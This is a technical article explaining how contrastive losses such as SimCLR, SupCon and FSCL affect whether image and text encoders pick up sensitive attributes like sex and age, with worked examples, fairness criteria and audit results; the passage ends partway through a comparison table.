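# Contrastive learning for fair representations

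## Contrastive losses, sensitive attributes and measures of fairness

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing samples with one another. The network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a vector (a list of numbers). Training moves the vectors of some pairs closer together and the vectors of other pairs further apart, and the designer decides which pairs belong together. In contrastive learning for fair representations, the designer picks pairs so that the vectors stay useful for some task, such as recognising an attribute of a face, while a sensitive attribute such as sex, age or ethnicity influences them as little as possible.

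Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not achieve this. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of browsing history. A visit to Pinterest correlates only slightly with being female, but a long enough browsing history contains many such weak signals, and together they let a classifier infer a person's sex fairly well. A photograph of a face has no separate column for sex to delete.

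Working on the vectors rather than on each classifier in turn also has a practical advantage. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) describe a data owner who sells representations to a vendor and cannot control what the vendor predicts from them. If the representation rules out unfair predictions, the owner does not have to trust the vendor.

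Throughout, each sample has an input $x$, a target label $y$ that the final classifier must predict, and a value $s$ of the sensitive attribute. All samples with the same $s$ form a sensitive group (e.g. all women), and all samples with the same $y$ and $s$ form a data group (e.g. women labelled attractive, a common label in face datasets).

### The encoder and the two stages of training

The encoder $F$ is the network that produces the vectors, and its output $h = F(x)$ is the representation, or embedding, of $x$. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the arrangement that most fairness work in this area adopts. Its encoder is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, and $h$ has 2,048 numbers. During training, a much smaller network, the projection head $G$, converts $h$ into a vector $z = G(h)$ of 128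 numbers. The contrastive loss is computed on $z$.

After this first stage, the practitioner discards the projection head and freezes the encoder's weights. The second stage trains a small classifier to predict $y$ from $h$, usually with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which grows as the classifier gives the true label a lower probability. Researchers call this procedure linear evaluation when the classifier is linear, and they use its accuracy to measure the quality of the representation. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses SimCLR as its main example and linear evaluation as its test.

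Chen and colleagues found that throwing away the trained component improves results, with $h$ beating $z$ by more than 10% under linear evaluation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They attribute this to the loss, which trains $z$ to be the same for altered versions of one image, so that $z$ loses whatever the alterations change, including some useful information. They checked this by rotating images during training and then asking a new classifier to recover the rotation. The classifier succeeded 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%.

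If $z$ can lose information that $h$ keeps, a loss that removes the sensitive attribute from $z$ may leave much of it in $h$, which the classifier receives. An auditor should therefore test $h$ for the sensitive attribute. Some methods avoid this problem because they have no projection head. For example, *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2021) applies its contrastive losses directly to the encoder's output.

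### The SimCLR and SupCon losses

SimCLR needs no labels. From a batch of $N$ images it makes $2N$ views, two from each image, by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Each view takes a turn as the anchor, the sample under comparison. The anchor's positive, which it should resemble, is the other view of the same image. All the remaining $2N-2$ views are its negatives, which it should not resemble. The loss is

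$$L_{\text{SimCLR}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2N} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $i$ is the anchor, $j(i)$ is its positive, and $A(i)$ is every view in the batch except $i$ itself. Each $z$ has length 1, so the dot product $z_i \cdot z_a$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, −1 when they are opposite. The number $\tau$ is the temperature. (Chen and colleagues also divide the sum by $2N$, which does not change the best encoder.)

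The fraction is the positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to everything else in the batch. Suppose an anchor has a cosine of 0.8 with its positive and cosines of 0.6 and 0 with two negatives. The positive's share is 0.44 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.88 at $\tau = 0.1$, because dividing by a small $\tau$ widens the differences between the cosines before the exponential is applied. A smaller $\tau$ also concentrates the push away from negatives on the nearer one, which accounts for 65% of it at $\tau = 1$ and more than 99% at $\tau = 0.1$.

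*Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) shows the same pattern in general. As the temperature falls, the penalty concentrates on the negatives most similar to the anchor, until only the nearest one or two count and performance collapses. As the temperature rises, the loss treats all negatives nearly equally. The best setting lies in between. In one of Chen and colleagues' set-ups, temperatures of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 gave ImageNet accuracies of 59.7%, 64.4%, 60.7% and 58.0%. Changing the set of negatives for fairness also changes which samples are nearest, so a temperature tuned for the ordinary loss may no longer be right.

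Where target labels exist, SimCLR wastes them. Two photographs of different dogs are negatives for each other, although a dog classifier would want them close. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, fixed this with a loss known as SupCon, in which every sample with the anchor's target label is a positive:

$$L_{\text{SupCon}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\; \sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\, \log \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

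$P(i)$ is the set of positives for anchor $i$, meaning all other views with the same $y$, and $|P(i)|$ is its size. The other symbols are defined as before. Dividing by $|P(i)|$ turns the inner sum into an average. Without this division, an anchor with 500 positives in the batch would add ten times as many terms to the loss as an anchor with 50, and common labels would dominate training.

The position of that factor affects accuracy. The version above reached 78.7% on ImageNet, but when Khosla and colleagues averaged inside the logarithm instead, the result was 67.4%. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the factor then only adds a constant to the loss, which has no effect on the gradient that updates the network. The gradients explain part of the difference. With the average outside, every positive has the same target share, $1/|P(i)|$, so the loss pulls strongly on positives that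 are still far from the anchor. With the average inside, the target shares follow the current similarities, so the loss pulls mostly on positives that are already close.

SupCon's denominator runs over the whole batch, including the anchor's other positives, so the loss pushes those away slightly while it draws one positive in. *SINCERE* (2023) points this out and notes that the original case for the loss was mainly its good results. SupCon reached 78.7% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, only slightly above the 78.2% from ordinary supervised training with cross-entropy. Fairness researchers took up the loss because its positives and negatives are explicit sets that a designer can edit. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022) edit the negatives in *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification*, where their loss FSCL uses only samples from the anchor's own sensitive group.

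### Three criteria on one table

We need a definition of fairness to judge whether any such edit works. Three are in common use, and all compare groups rather than individuals. Below, $\hat y$ is the classifier's prediction, and $\hat y = 1$ is the positive outcome.

Demographic parity requires every sensitive group $s$ to receive positive predictions at the same rate, regardless of the true labels, so $P(\hat y = 1 \mid s)$ is the same for every $s$. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two criteria that take the true label $y$ into account. Equalized odds requires $P(\hat y = 1 \mid s, y)$ to be the same for every $s$, separately for $y = 1$ and $y = 0$, so the groups have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity requires this only for $y = 1$, so only the true positive rates must be equal.

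Suppose a test set has 100 women, 60 of whom have $y = 1$, and 100 men, 20 of whom have $y = 1$, so the base rates are 60% and 20%. Three models make the following positive predictions.

| Model | Group | Among those with $y=1$ | Among those with $y=0$ | Among all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Women | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 52% |
| Model 1 | Men | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24% |
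| Model 2 | Women | 48 of 60 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 52% |
| Model 2 | Men | 16 of 20 (80%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 52% |
| Model 3 | Women | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 40% |
| Model 3 | Men | 20 of 20 (100%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 40% |

Model 1 satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but not demographic parity, because women receive the positive prediction more than twice as often as men. Model 2 gives men 28 more false positives, which achieves demographic parity and preserves equal opportunity. It violates equalized odds, however, because the false positive rate is now 10% for women and 45% for men. Model 3 satisfies only demographic parity, because its false negative rate is 50% for women and 0% for men.

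Model 3 shows a flaw that Hardt and colleagues identify in demographic parity, which lets a decision-maker choose carefully in one group and carelessly in another as long as the rates of positive predictions match. They also object that it rules out the perfect predictor, $\hat y = y$, whenever base rates differ. In this table, a perfect model would give positive predictions to 60% of women and 20% of men. This second objection assumes that the labels can be trusted. If the labels reflect prejudice, a predictor that matches them perfectly satisfies equalized odds and reproduces the prejudice.

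Model 1's failure on demographic parity was unavoidable, and the reason takes one line. A group's overall rate of positive predictions is its base rate times the true positive rate, plus the remainder times the false positive rate. If both groups share the same two rates, subtracting gives

$$P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{women}) - P(\hat y = 1 \mid \text{men}) = (p_{\text{women}} - p_{\text{men}})(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

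where $p$ is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. For Model 1 that is $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, the gap between 52% and 24%. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal, or if the true and false positive rates are, in which case the prediction has nothing to do with the true label.

Papers often summarize equalized odds with a single number. The EO gap is the difference between the groups' rates of positive prediction within each true label, averaged over the labels. It is 0 for Model 1, 17.5 percentage points for Model 2 (the average of 0 and 35) and 25 for Model 3. Other papers calculate the number differently. Madras and colleagues add the two differences instead of averaging them, which gives Model 2 a score of 35. Shen and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, take the root mean square of the gaps in correct recognition over all target labels, which gives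 Model 2 a score of 24.7. With two labels, the true-positive-rate gap they describe covers both kinds of error, because recognising a $y = 0$ sample correctly is the same as avoiding a false positive.

Papers also use different fairness criteria. *FairContrast* (2025), a contrastive method for tabular data, uses demographic parity as its main measure. Its fairness scores therefore measure something different from an EO gap reported in another paper.

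### A representation without the attribute, and predictions with equal errors

All three criteria concern predictions, but contrastive training acts on representations. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han et al., 2022) distinguishes the two goals. Representational fairness means that nobody can recover $s$ from $h$. Empirical fairness means that the classifier performs equally well for each sensitive group. The usual measure of representational fairness is leakage, which is how often a probe (a separate classifier trained to predict $s$ from $h$) is right on new samples. With two groups of equal size, a probe that scores 50% does no better than guessing.

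The first goal leads to demographic parity. If the representations of women and men have the same distribution, so that $h$ is independent of $s$, then any classifier that takes only $h$ as input has the same rate of positive predictions for both groups, even if a hostile vendor builds it. Conversely, if the distributions differ, some region of the space contains a larger share of the women than of the men, and a classifier that predicts 1 inside that region and 0 outside it violates demographic parity. Demographic parity is therefore guaranteed for every possible classifier on $h$ exactly when $h$ is independent of $s$.

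The same argument applied within each target label gives equalized odds. If women with $y = 1$ and men with $y = 1$ have the same distribution of $h$, any classifier on $h$ has the same true positive rate for both. If the same is true at $y = 0$, the false positive rates also match. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) prove this formally in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) expresses fairness criteria in terms of mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. Equalized odds corresponds to low mutual information between $h$ and $s$ given the label, and equal opportunity corresponds to low mutual information at $y = 1$ only.

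With unequal base rates, these two kinds of independence conflict. A perfect encoder for the table above would output $y$ and nothing else. It satisfies independence within each label, because its output contains no further information about sex once $y$ is known. Yet a probe that predicts "woman" whenever $y = 1$ and "man" whenever $y = 0$ is right for 60 women and 80 men, or 140 of 200 people, so the leakage is 70%. Lowering the leakage to 50% would require losing some of the information about $y$. Zhao and colleagues, drawing on an earlier theorem, show that if $h$ is independent of $s$, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates. Here that difference is 40 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more.

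Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give the most recent and most general form of the conflict. They show that when base rates differ, features that hide the group both overall and within each outcome carry no predictive signal. Features that hide the group only partly can keep some signal, but the more base rates differ, the more fairness a designer must give up to keep the same amount of signal. A practitioner therefore has to decide which kind of independence to aim for before choosing a loss.

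The conflict may not show up in a benchmark. In the tweet data that Shen and colleagues used in 2021, the target label is sentiment and the sensitive attribute is whether the author writes in African American or Standard American English. Happy tweets make up 80% of the training samples in African American English and 20% of those in Standard American English. But the test set holds equal numbers of each combination of sentiment and dialect, so the base rates are the same and a method can score well on both leakage and error rates. It could not fully do both on deployment data with unequal base rates.

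Equal error rates do not require a clean representation. If an encoder stored sex in one coordinate of $h$, the probe would predict sex with 100% accuracy, but a classifier that gave that coordinate zero weight could still have an EO gap of zero. The guarantee would be lost, though, because the next classifier built on the same encoder might use the coordinate. In their 2022 experiments on text, Shen and colleagues found no correlation between the two goals across a range of debiasing methods.

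### Adversarial training, the older alternative

Before contrastive losses, the standard way to remove $s$ from a representation was adversarial training. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict $s$ from $h$, and the encoder trains to make it fail. Zhao and colleagues write the usual objective as

$$\min_{F,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\; \text{CE}(c(h),\, y) \;-\; \lambda\, \text{CE}(a(h),\, s)$$

where $c$ is the classifier, $a$ the adversary, CE the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ the weight on fairness. The adversary lowers its own error at guessing $s$, while the encoder raises that error and keeps the classifier's low. Many implementations use a gradient reversal layer (GRL), which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) names the 2016 system of Edwards and Storkey as one of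 the earliest of this type. Madras and colleagues later proved that an adversary which sees only $h$ limits how far any classifier can depart from demographic parity, and that one which also sees $y$ does the same for equalized odds. Their proof assumes the best possible adversary, and a weak one will make the representation look fairer than it is. Training two networks against each other is also hard to tune and slow. On the tweet data, the adversarial system that Shen and colleagues tested in 2021, with three adversaries, took 6.5 times as long to train as plain cross-entropy.

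## Why ordinary contrastive training picks up the sensitive attribute

The SimCLR and SupCon losses contain no term for sex, age or ethnicity, yet encoders trained with either loss usually encode such attributes. Park and colleagues give two reasons why this happens with SupCon. First, encoding the sensitive attribute lowers the loss when the attribute correlates with the target label. Second, large data groups supply most of the anchors and positives, so training mainly improves the vectors of those groups.

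### How encoding sex lowers the loss

Suppose a batch holds 9 women and 1 man with $y=1$, and 1 woman and 9 men with $y=0$, and the temperature is 0.5. An encoder that is blind to sex gives every pair with the same label a similarity (cosine) of 0.5 and every other pair a similarity of 0. Each anchor has 9 positives and 10 negatives, so its SupCon loss is

$$\log\left(9e^{0.5/0.5} + 10e^{0}\right) - 0.5/0.5 = 2.54$$

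Now suppose the encoder also encodes sex, which adds 0.3 to the similarity of every same-sex pair and subtracts 0.3 from every mixed pair.

| Samples | Number | Loss, blind to sex | Loss, encoding sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with $y=1$, men with $y=0$ | 18 | 2.54 | 2.40 |
| Man with $y=1$, woman with $y=0$ | 2 | 2.54 | 3.01 |
| Mean of the batch | 20 | 2.54 | 2.46 |

For a woman with $y=1$, 8 of the 9 positives are women and 9 of the 10 negatives are men, so encoding sex helps separate positives from negatives. For the one man with $y=1$, all the positives are women and 9 of the 10 negatives are men, so encoding sex moves him towards the wrong label. Training lowers the mean loss, and encoding sex reduces it because the first kind of sample is nine times as common. If the four data groups had equal weight in the mean, encoding sex would raise it to 2.71.

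### The theorem and its weak steps

Park and colleagues state a theorem that the SupCon loss is lower at moments in training when the vectors carry more information about $s$. They prove it in the appendix for an idealised dataset with $m$ target labels and $m$ sensitive groups, where all labels are equally common and so are all groups. Each label has its own dominant sensitive group, which is $r$ times as large as any other group within that label, and $r$ must be at least $m^2$. With two labels and two sexes, $r$ must be at least 4.

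The proof splits the loss into the similarities between anchors and positives, which lower it, and the logarithms of the denominators, which raise it. It then assumes that when the vectors carry more information about sex, same-sex pairs become more similar and mixed pairs less similar. Park and colleagues call this assumption a conjecture, and it can fail. For example, if the women's vectors point north or south and the men's point east or west, a classifier can separate the sexes perfectly, but the average cosine similarity is about 0 for both same-sex and mixed pairs.

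Next, the proof assumes that the average proportional rise for same-sex pairs equals the average proportional fall for mixed pairs, so only the number of each kind of pair matters. Suppose there are two labels, one of which has $rC$ members of one sex and $C$ of the other. Its positives then include $(r^2+1)C^2$ same-sex pairs and $2rC^2$ mixed pairs, a difference of $(r-1)^2C^2$. Same-sex pairs therefore outnumber mixed pairs whenever $r \neq 1$, so encoding sex raises the average similarity of positives. The bound of $m^2$ is stricter than this step needs.

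For the denominators, the proof also assumes that same-sex and mixed pairs start out about equally similar. With two labels, the rises and falls then cancel and the denominators stay the same. But this assumption conflicts with the correlation that the theorem is about. When sex and label correlate, most samples that share a typical anchor's sex are also its positives, and the encoder has already placed them close to it. In the batch of 20, for a woman with $y=1$ and an encoder blind to sex, the average of $\exp(\text{similarity}/\tau)$ is 2.53 over the other women and 1.17 over the men. Encoding sex therefore enlarges the denominators. The change in the positives lowers the mean loss by 0.36 and the change in the denominators raises it by 0.28, so the loss falls by only 0.08.

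In a less lopsided batch, the denominators can have the larger effect. With 4 women and 1 man at $y=1$ and the reverse at $y=0$, the same change of 0.3 raises the mean loss from 1.76 to 1.82. Even with a ratio of 5 to 1, which is above the theorem's bound, the mean rises from 1.975 to 1.984, so the theorem as stated is false for changes of this size.

For small changes its conclusion is more general than the proof suggests. If the encoder adds and subtracts 0.1 instead of 0.3, the mean loss in the 4-to-1 batch falls from 1.76 to 1.75. In a large batch with equal numbers of each label, a small change of $\varepsilon$ in the similarities alters the mean loss by approximately

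$$-\,2(1-w)\,d^2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\tau}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the share of women at $y=1$ and at $y=0$, and $w$ is the positives' share of the denominator. This is negative whenever the shares differ at all, with no minimum ratio. Starting from an encoder that is blind to sex, SupCon therefore favours encoding at least a little of it.

Park and colleagues run most of their tests on CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Its training set has 64,589 women and 19,014 men labelled attractive, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. It has 49,247 men and 29,920 women not labelled attractive, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. Both ratios are below the 4 that the proof requires. But women make up 77.3% of the people labelled attractive and 37.8% of the rest, so $d$ is 0.395 and a small step towards encoding sex still lowers the loss.

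Two of the other datasets that Park and colleagues use do reach the bound. They sampled training sets at ratios of 2, 3 and 4 to 1 from UTK Face, a collection of about 20,000 faces labelled by sex, age and ethnicity. They also built a set of dog and cat photographs in which fur colour correlates with species at 5 to 1. On UTK Face, fairness was worse at higher ratios, as the correlation account predicts.

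### What happens as training continues

As the encoder gets better at separating the labels, the positives come to account for nearly all of the denominator, so the factor $1-w$ in the formula shrinks, and the advantage of encoding sex shrinks with it. The advantage disappears at the lowest possible loss, where *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) found that all samples with the same label end up at a single point and the points for different labels lie as far apart as possible. In the batch of 20, this arrangement has a loss of 2.22, lower than the 2.46 of the encoder that encodes sex. Its vectors contain only the label, so they reveal sex only as far as the label does.

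Real training may stop well before that point. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), Xue, Joshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with SupCon on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader categories, using only the 20 categories as labels. The network's accuracy at recognising the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs (passes through the data) before falling, while its accuracy on the 20 categories never fell. If sex within a label behaves like a class within a category, an encoder could learn to encode sex early in training and lose that information later. Park and colleagues train for 100 epochs, although epoch counts on such different datasets are hard to compare.

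Xue and colleagues also prove that collapse on the training samples does not guarantee collapse on new ones. Many encoders reach the minimum loss, and some of them still separate the finer classes at test time. The minimum-loss encoder with the smallest weights does not separate them, and the researchers suspect that ordinary training tends towards such simple solutions. Their theory assumes that every combination of category and finer class is equally common, which rules out the correlation between $y$ and $s$ that causes the problem here. The results may also not carry over to the classifier, because the loss acts on the projection head's output $z$, while the classifier receives $h$.

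Collapse is usually a defect, because it discards detail that other tasks may need. In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) derive settings that avoid it when supervised and self-supervised losses are combined. Combining the two losses raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 26.1% to 41.4% in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. If the finer classes are the sexes, the same combination could preserve the information that a fairness method aims to remove.

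### Large data groups carry most of the weight

SupCon averages over each anchor's positives, which gives every anchor the same weight and larger data groups more total weight. In CelebA, attractive women supply 40% of all anchors and attractive men 12%. Women therefore make up 77% of an attractive anchor's positives, whether the anchor is a woman or a man.

The two imbalances multiply. Among samples labelled attractive, pairs of women account for 60% of the pull that SupCon applies, mixed pairs for 35% and pairs of men for 5%. Women outnumber men 3.4 to 1 in this set, but the total pull between women is 11.5 times that between men. Park and colleagues argue that, as a result, the large groups become more compact and move further from the opposite label, while the small groups stay more spread out and closer to it. A classifier then makes more mistakes on the small groups. They plot SupCon's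 vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The plot shows four clusters, one for each combination of label and sex, with the minority clusters nearer to the opposite label. It covers only 50 samples per group, and t-SNE can distort distances between clusters.

SupCon performs badly under a related kind of imbalance. Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *A Tale of Two Classes*, trained encoders on three sets of nature photographs, each with two classes. With equal classes, SupCon's accuracy was above 90%. When one class made up 5% or 1% of the training data, accuracy on a balanced test set fell to between 50% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Nearly all the vectors ended up in one small region. Cross-entropy's accuracy also fell, from 81.1% to 61.4% on the plant photographs when the rarer class made up 5%. These experiments varied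 the balance of target labels and did not include sensitive groups, so they make Park and colleagues' account plausible but don't test it directly.

### SupCon and cross-entropy on CelebA

With attractiveness as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute, SupCon has an EO gap of 30.5 percentage points, compared with 27.8 for cross-entropy, averaged over three runs. SupCon is also slightly more accurate, at 80.5% against 79.6%. Park and colleagues report results for six pairings of a target label with a sensitive attribute. The table lists the EO gaps for each pairing and the strength of its correlation in the training set, measured as the difference $d$ in the share of women, or of people labelled young, between the two values of the target label.

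| Target | Sensitive attribute | Difference in share (points) | SupCon EO gap | Cross-entropy EO gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose | Sex | 43.4 | 20.7 | 17.6 |
| Attractive | Sex | 39.5 | 30.5 | 27.8 |
| Bags under eyes | Sex | 36.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Attractive | Age | 32.3 | 21.7 | 16.8 |
| Big nose | Age | 28.5 | 16.9 | 14.7 |
| Bags under eyes | Age | 24.5 | 10.8 | 12.7 |

SupCon is less fair than cross-entropy in five of the six pairings, the exception being bags under the eyes with age. It is fairer in the other three pairings, which combine several attributes. Its gap is 22.8 against 30.0 for attractiveness and an open mouth with sex, 24.4 against 31.3 for attractiveness with sex and age, and 12.5 against 12.9 for a big nose and bags under the eyes with sex, though this last difference is well within the variation between runs. Over all nine pairings, the average gap is 20.1 for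 SupCon and 19.9 for cross-entropy.

The choice between these two losses therefore makes little difference to fairness on average. The data seem to matter more. For both losses, the gap is smallest where the correlation is weakest and tends to grow with the correlation, although big nose and sex is an exception. Six pairings from one dataset cannot establish this relation firmly. The EO gap also tests the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem concerns the information in the vectors and does not cover cross-entropy. The results do show that replacing SupCon with cross-entropy does not solve the problem, which is why Park and colleagues change the set of negatives instead.

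### Encoders trained without target labels

SimCLR trains without target labels, so a correlation between $y$ and $s$ cannot explain what it encodes. It probably encodes sex because sex helps to tell an anchor's positive from many of the negatives. The positive is another view of the same person and always has the same sex, while about half the negatives in a mixed batch do not. Cropping and colour distortion usually leave sex visible. Xue and colleagues analyse the general case and find that self-supervised contrastive learning favours features that differ strongly between samples and survive augmentation. If the vectors have too few dimensions, these features can crowd out the ones that a later task needs. On CelebA, SimCLR's EO gap for attractiveness and sex is almost as large as SupCon's.

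Recent audits of medical encoders find the same attributes in the vectors. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) froze five published encoders and trained random forests to predict a patient's recorded sex from the encoders' output. They kept each person's scans entirely in either the training data or the test data. The highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and men) was 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on the other. Three of the five encoders had been trained with a contrastive loss, one of them with SimCLR's, so these scores do not isolate the effect of contrastive training. The datasets are also small, with 150 and 69 people.

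Methods trained without negatives (mismatched pairs) also encode these attributes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested three frozen encoders on chest X-rays. BiomedCLIP learned by contrasting matched and mismatched image-caption pairs. DINOv2 and its radiology counterpart RAD-DINO learned by self-distillation, in which one copy of a network trains to match another. The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Linear probes gave the following scores on CheXpert, a public X-ray collection.

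| Encoder | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RAD-DINO | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

BiomedCLIP, the contrastive encoder, has the lowest score in every column. Training on CheXpert images may have inflated RAD-DINO's scores, but DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, also scores higher than BiomedCLIP.

A probe can score well merely because the attribute correlates with the target label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from what the vectors add, and shows that the label alone gives an AUROC of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\beta|$, where $\beta$ is the difference between the groups in how often the label is positive. For attractiveness and sex in CelebA's training set, $\beta$ is 0.405, so the label alone gives 0.70. The paper also measures how well an attacker recovers one attribute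 among samples that share the value of another, using four encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE) and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them only weakly correlated. Even after erasing what a linear classifier could read across the whole dataset, the average AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.90. Encoders thus retain visible attributes whether or not these correlate with a later task, although the attributes in this experiment only stand in for sensitive ones.

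The kind of probe affects what an audit finds. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports that simple classifiers recovered sex and age above chance from every encoder tested. For race, a nearest-neighbour classifier performed close to chance on almost all of them and a linear probe failed on some, but a small neural network succeeded. An auditor who used only the first two could have concluded that some encoders did not encode race.

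Attributes also differ in where an encoder stores them. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) traces gender bias in CLIP to a few attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of an image. Disabling candidate heads for age had weaker and less consistent effects, which suggests that CLIP spreads information about age more widely.

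Other audits measure performance by group. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a 23% drop in performance between images from the highest and lowest income levels. The relative difference between Europe and Africa is over 14%, compared with over 17% for DINOv2. *SLICES* (2026), a benchmark for encoders of intensive-care records, reports the gap between the best and worst groups' AUPRC, a score from 0 to 1 suited to rare outcomes. The gaps range from 0.004 to 0.095 for gender, 0.033 to 0.172 for age and 0.080 to 0.513 for race. The minimum group size was only 50 patients, and some groups may have had too few positive outcomes for a stable score. The benchmark therefore does not rank methods by fairness or attribute the gaps to a cause.

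Askari and Golnari come closer to a causal test. With BiomedCLIP, the rate at which classifiers wrongly called sick patients healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasing the sex, race and age information that a linear classifier could read cut this difference to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, it fell from 13.6 to 10.1. The difference between Black and white patients narrowed from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but three runs were too few to rule out chance. The difference between the sexes was close to zero before and after erasure, even though sex could be predicted almost perfectly from RAD-DINO's vectors.

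## Choosing pairs when every sample has both labels

Fair Supervised Contrastive Loss (FSCL) keeps all of SupCon's positives and removes some of its negatives. It assumes that every training sample has a target label and a known value of the sensitive attribute, such as sex. It uses the attribute only to choose pairs during training. The encoder never receives the attribute as an input, so the finished classifier can run without it.

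### Four kinds of pair

The other samples in a batch fall into four sets, depending on whether they share the anchor's target label and whether they share its sex. Park and colleagues give each set a name. The table shows the size of each set when the anchor is a woman with $y=1$ in the earlier batch of 20.

| Set | Target label | Sex | Members | In SupCon | In FSCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG (intra-group) | Same | Same | 8 women with $y=1$ | Positives | Positives |
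| SG (sensitive inter-group) | Same | Different | 1 man with $y=1$ | Positives | Positives |
| TG (target inter-group) | Different | Same | 1 woman with $y=0$ | Negatives | Negatives |
| TSG (target and sensitive inter-group) | Different | Different | 9 men with $y=0$ | Negatives | Unused |

The loss is

$$L_{\text{FSCL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\; \sum_{p \in P(i)} \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\, \log \frac{e^{\,z_i \cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{n \in T(i)} e^{\,z_i \cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

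where $T(i)$ is the anchor's TG set and the other symbols have the same meaning as in SupCon. The numerator is unchanged. The denominator has lost the TSG samples and also the positives.

A feature helps distinguish positives from negatives only if they differ in it. In FSCL, an IG positive and a TG negative both have the anchor's sex, so sex doesn't help separate them. An SG positive has the other sex while the negatives still have the anchor's, so an encoder that represents sex places the positive farther from the anchor and the negatives closer to it.

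The SG positives also keep the two sexes aligned. Without them, an encoder could place women with $y=1$ and men with $y=0$ at one point, and women with $y=0$ and men with $y=1$ at another. The labels would be perfectly separated within each sex, but no classifier could recover them from the vectors. Pulling together women and men who share a label prevents this. It also separates the TSG pairs, which the loss never acts on directly, because a woman with $y=1$ moves towards the men with $y=1$, and the loss pushes those men away from the men with $y=0$.

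### The batch of 20 under FSCL

It is easiest to follow the similarities after division by the temperature. For an encoder blind to sex, these are 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for all others. Encoding sex adds 0.6 for same-sex pairs and subtracts 0.6 for mixed pairs. The margin, meaning the positive's similarity minus the negative's, then changes as follows:

- For a same-sex positive, the similarity rises from 1 to 1.6 and the TG negative's rises from 0 to 0.6, so the margin is 1.0 before and after.
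- For a cross-sex positive, the similarity falls from 1 to 0.4 while the TG negative's rises to 0.6, so the margin falls from 1.0 to −0.2. The anchor is now closer to a sample with the wrong label than to one with the right label.

Averaging over each anchor's positives gives the losses.

| Samples | Number | FSCL, blind to sex | FSCL, encoding sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with $y=1$, men with $y=0$ | 18 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
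| Man with $y=1$, woman with $y=0$ | 2 | 1.20 | 2.40 |
| Mean of the batch | 20 | −0.78 | −0.54 |

The positive no longer appears in the denominator, so the fraction can exceed 1 and the loss can be negative. Encoding sex now raises the loss for all 20 anchors, whereas under SupCon it lowered the loss for 18 of them.

FSCL changes the denominator in two ways. The next table gives the mean loss of the same batch with four different denominators, to help check which change matters.

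| Samples in the denominator | Blind to sex | Encoding sex |
|---|---|---|
| All other samples (SupCon) | 2.54 | 2.46 |
| All negatives, without the positives | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| Same-sex negatives and the positives | 2.26 | 2.36 |
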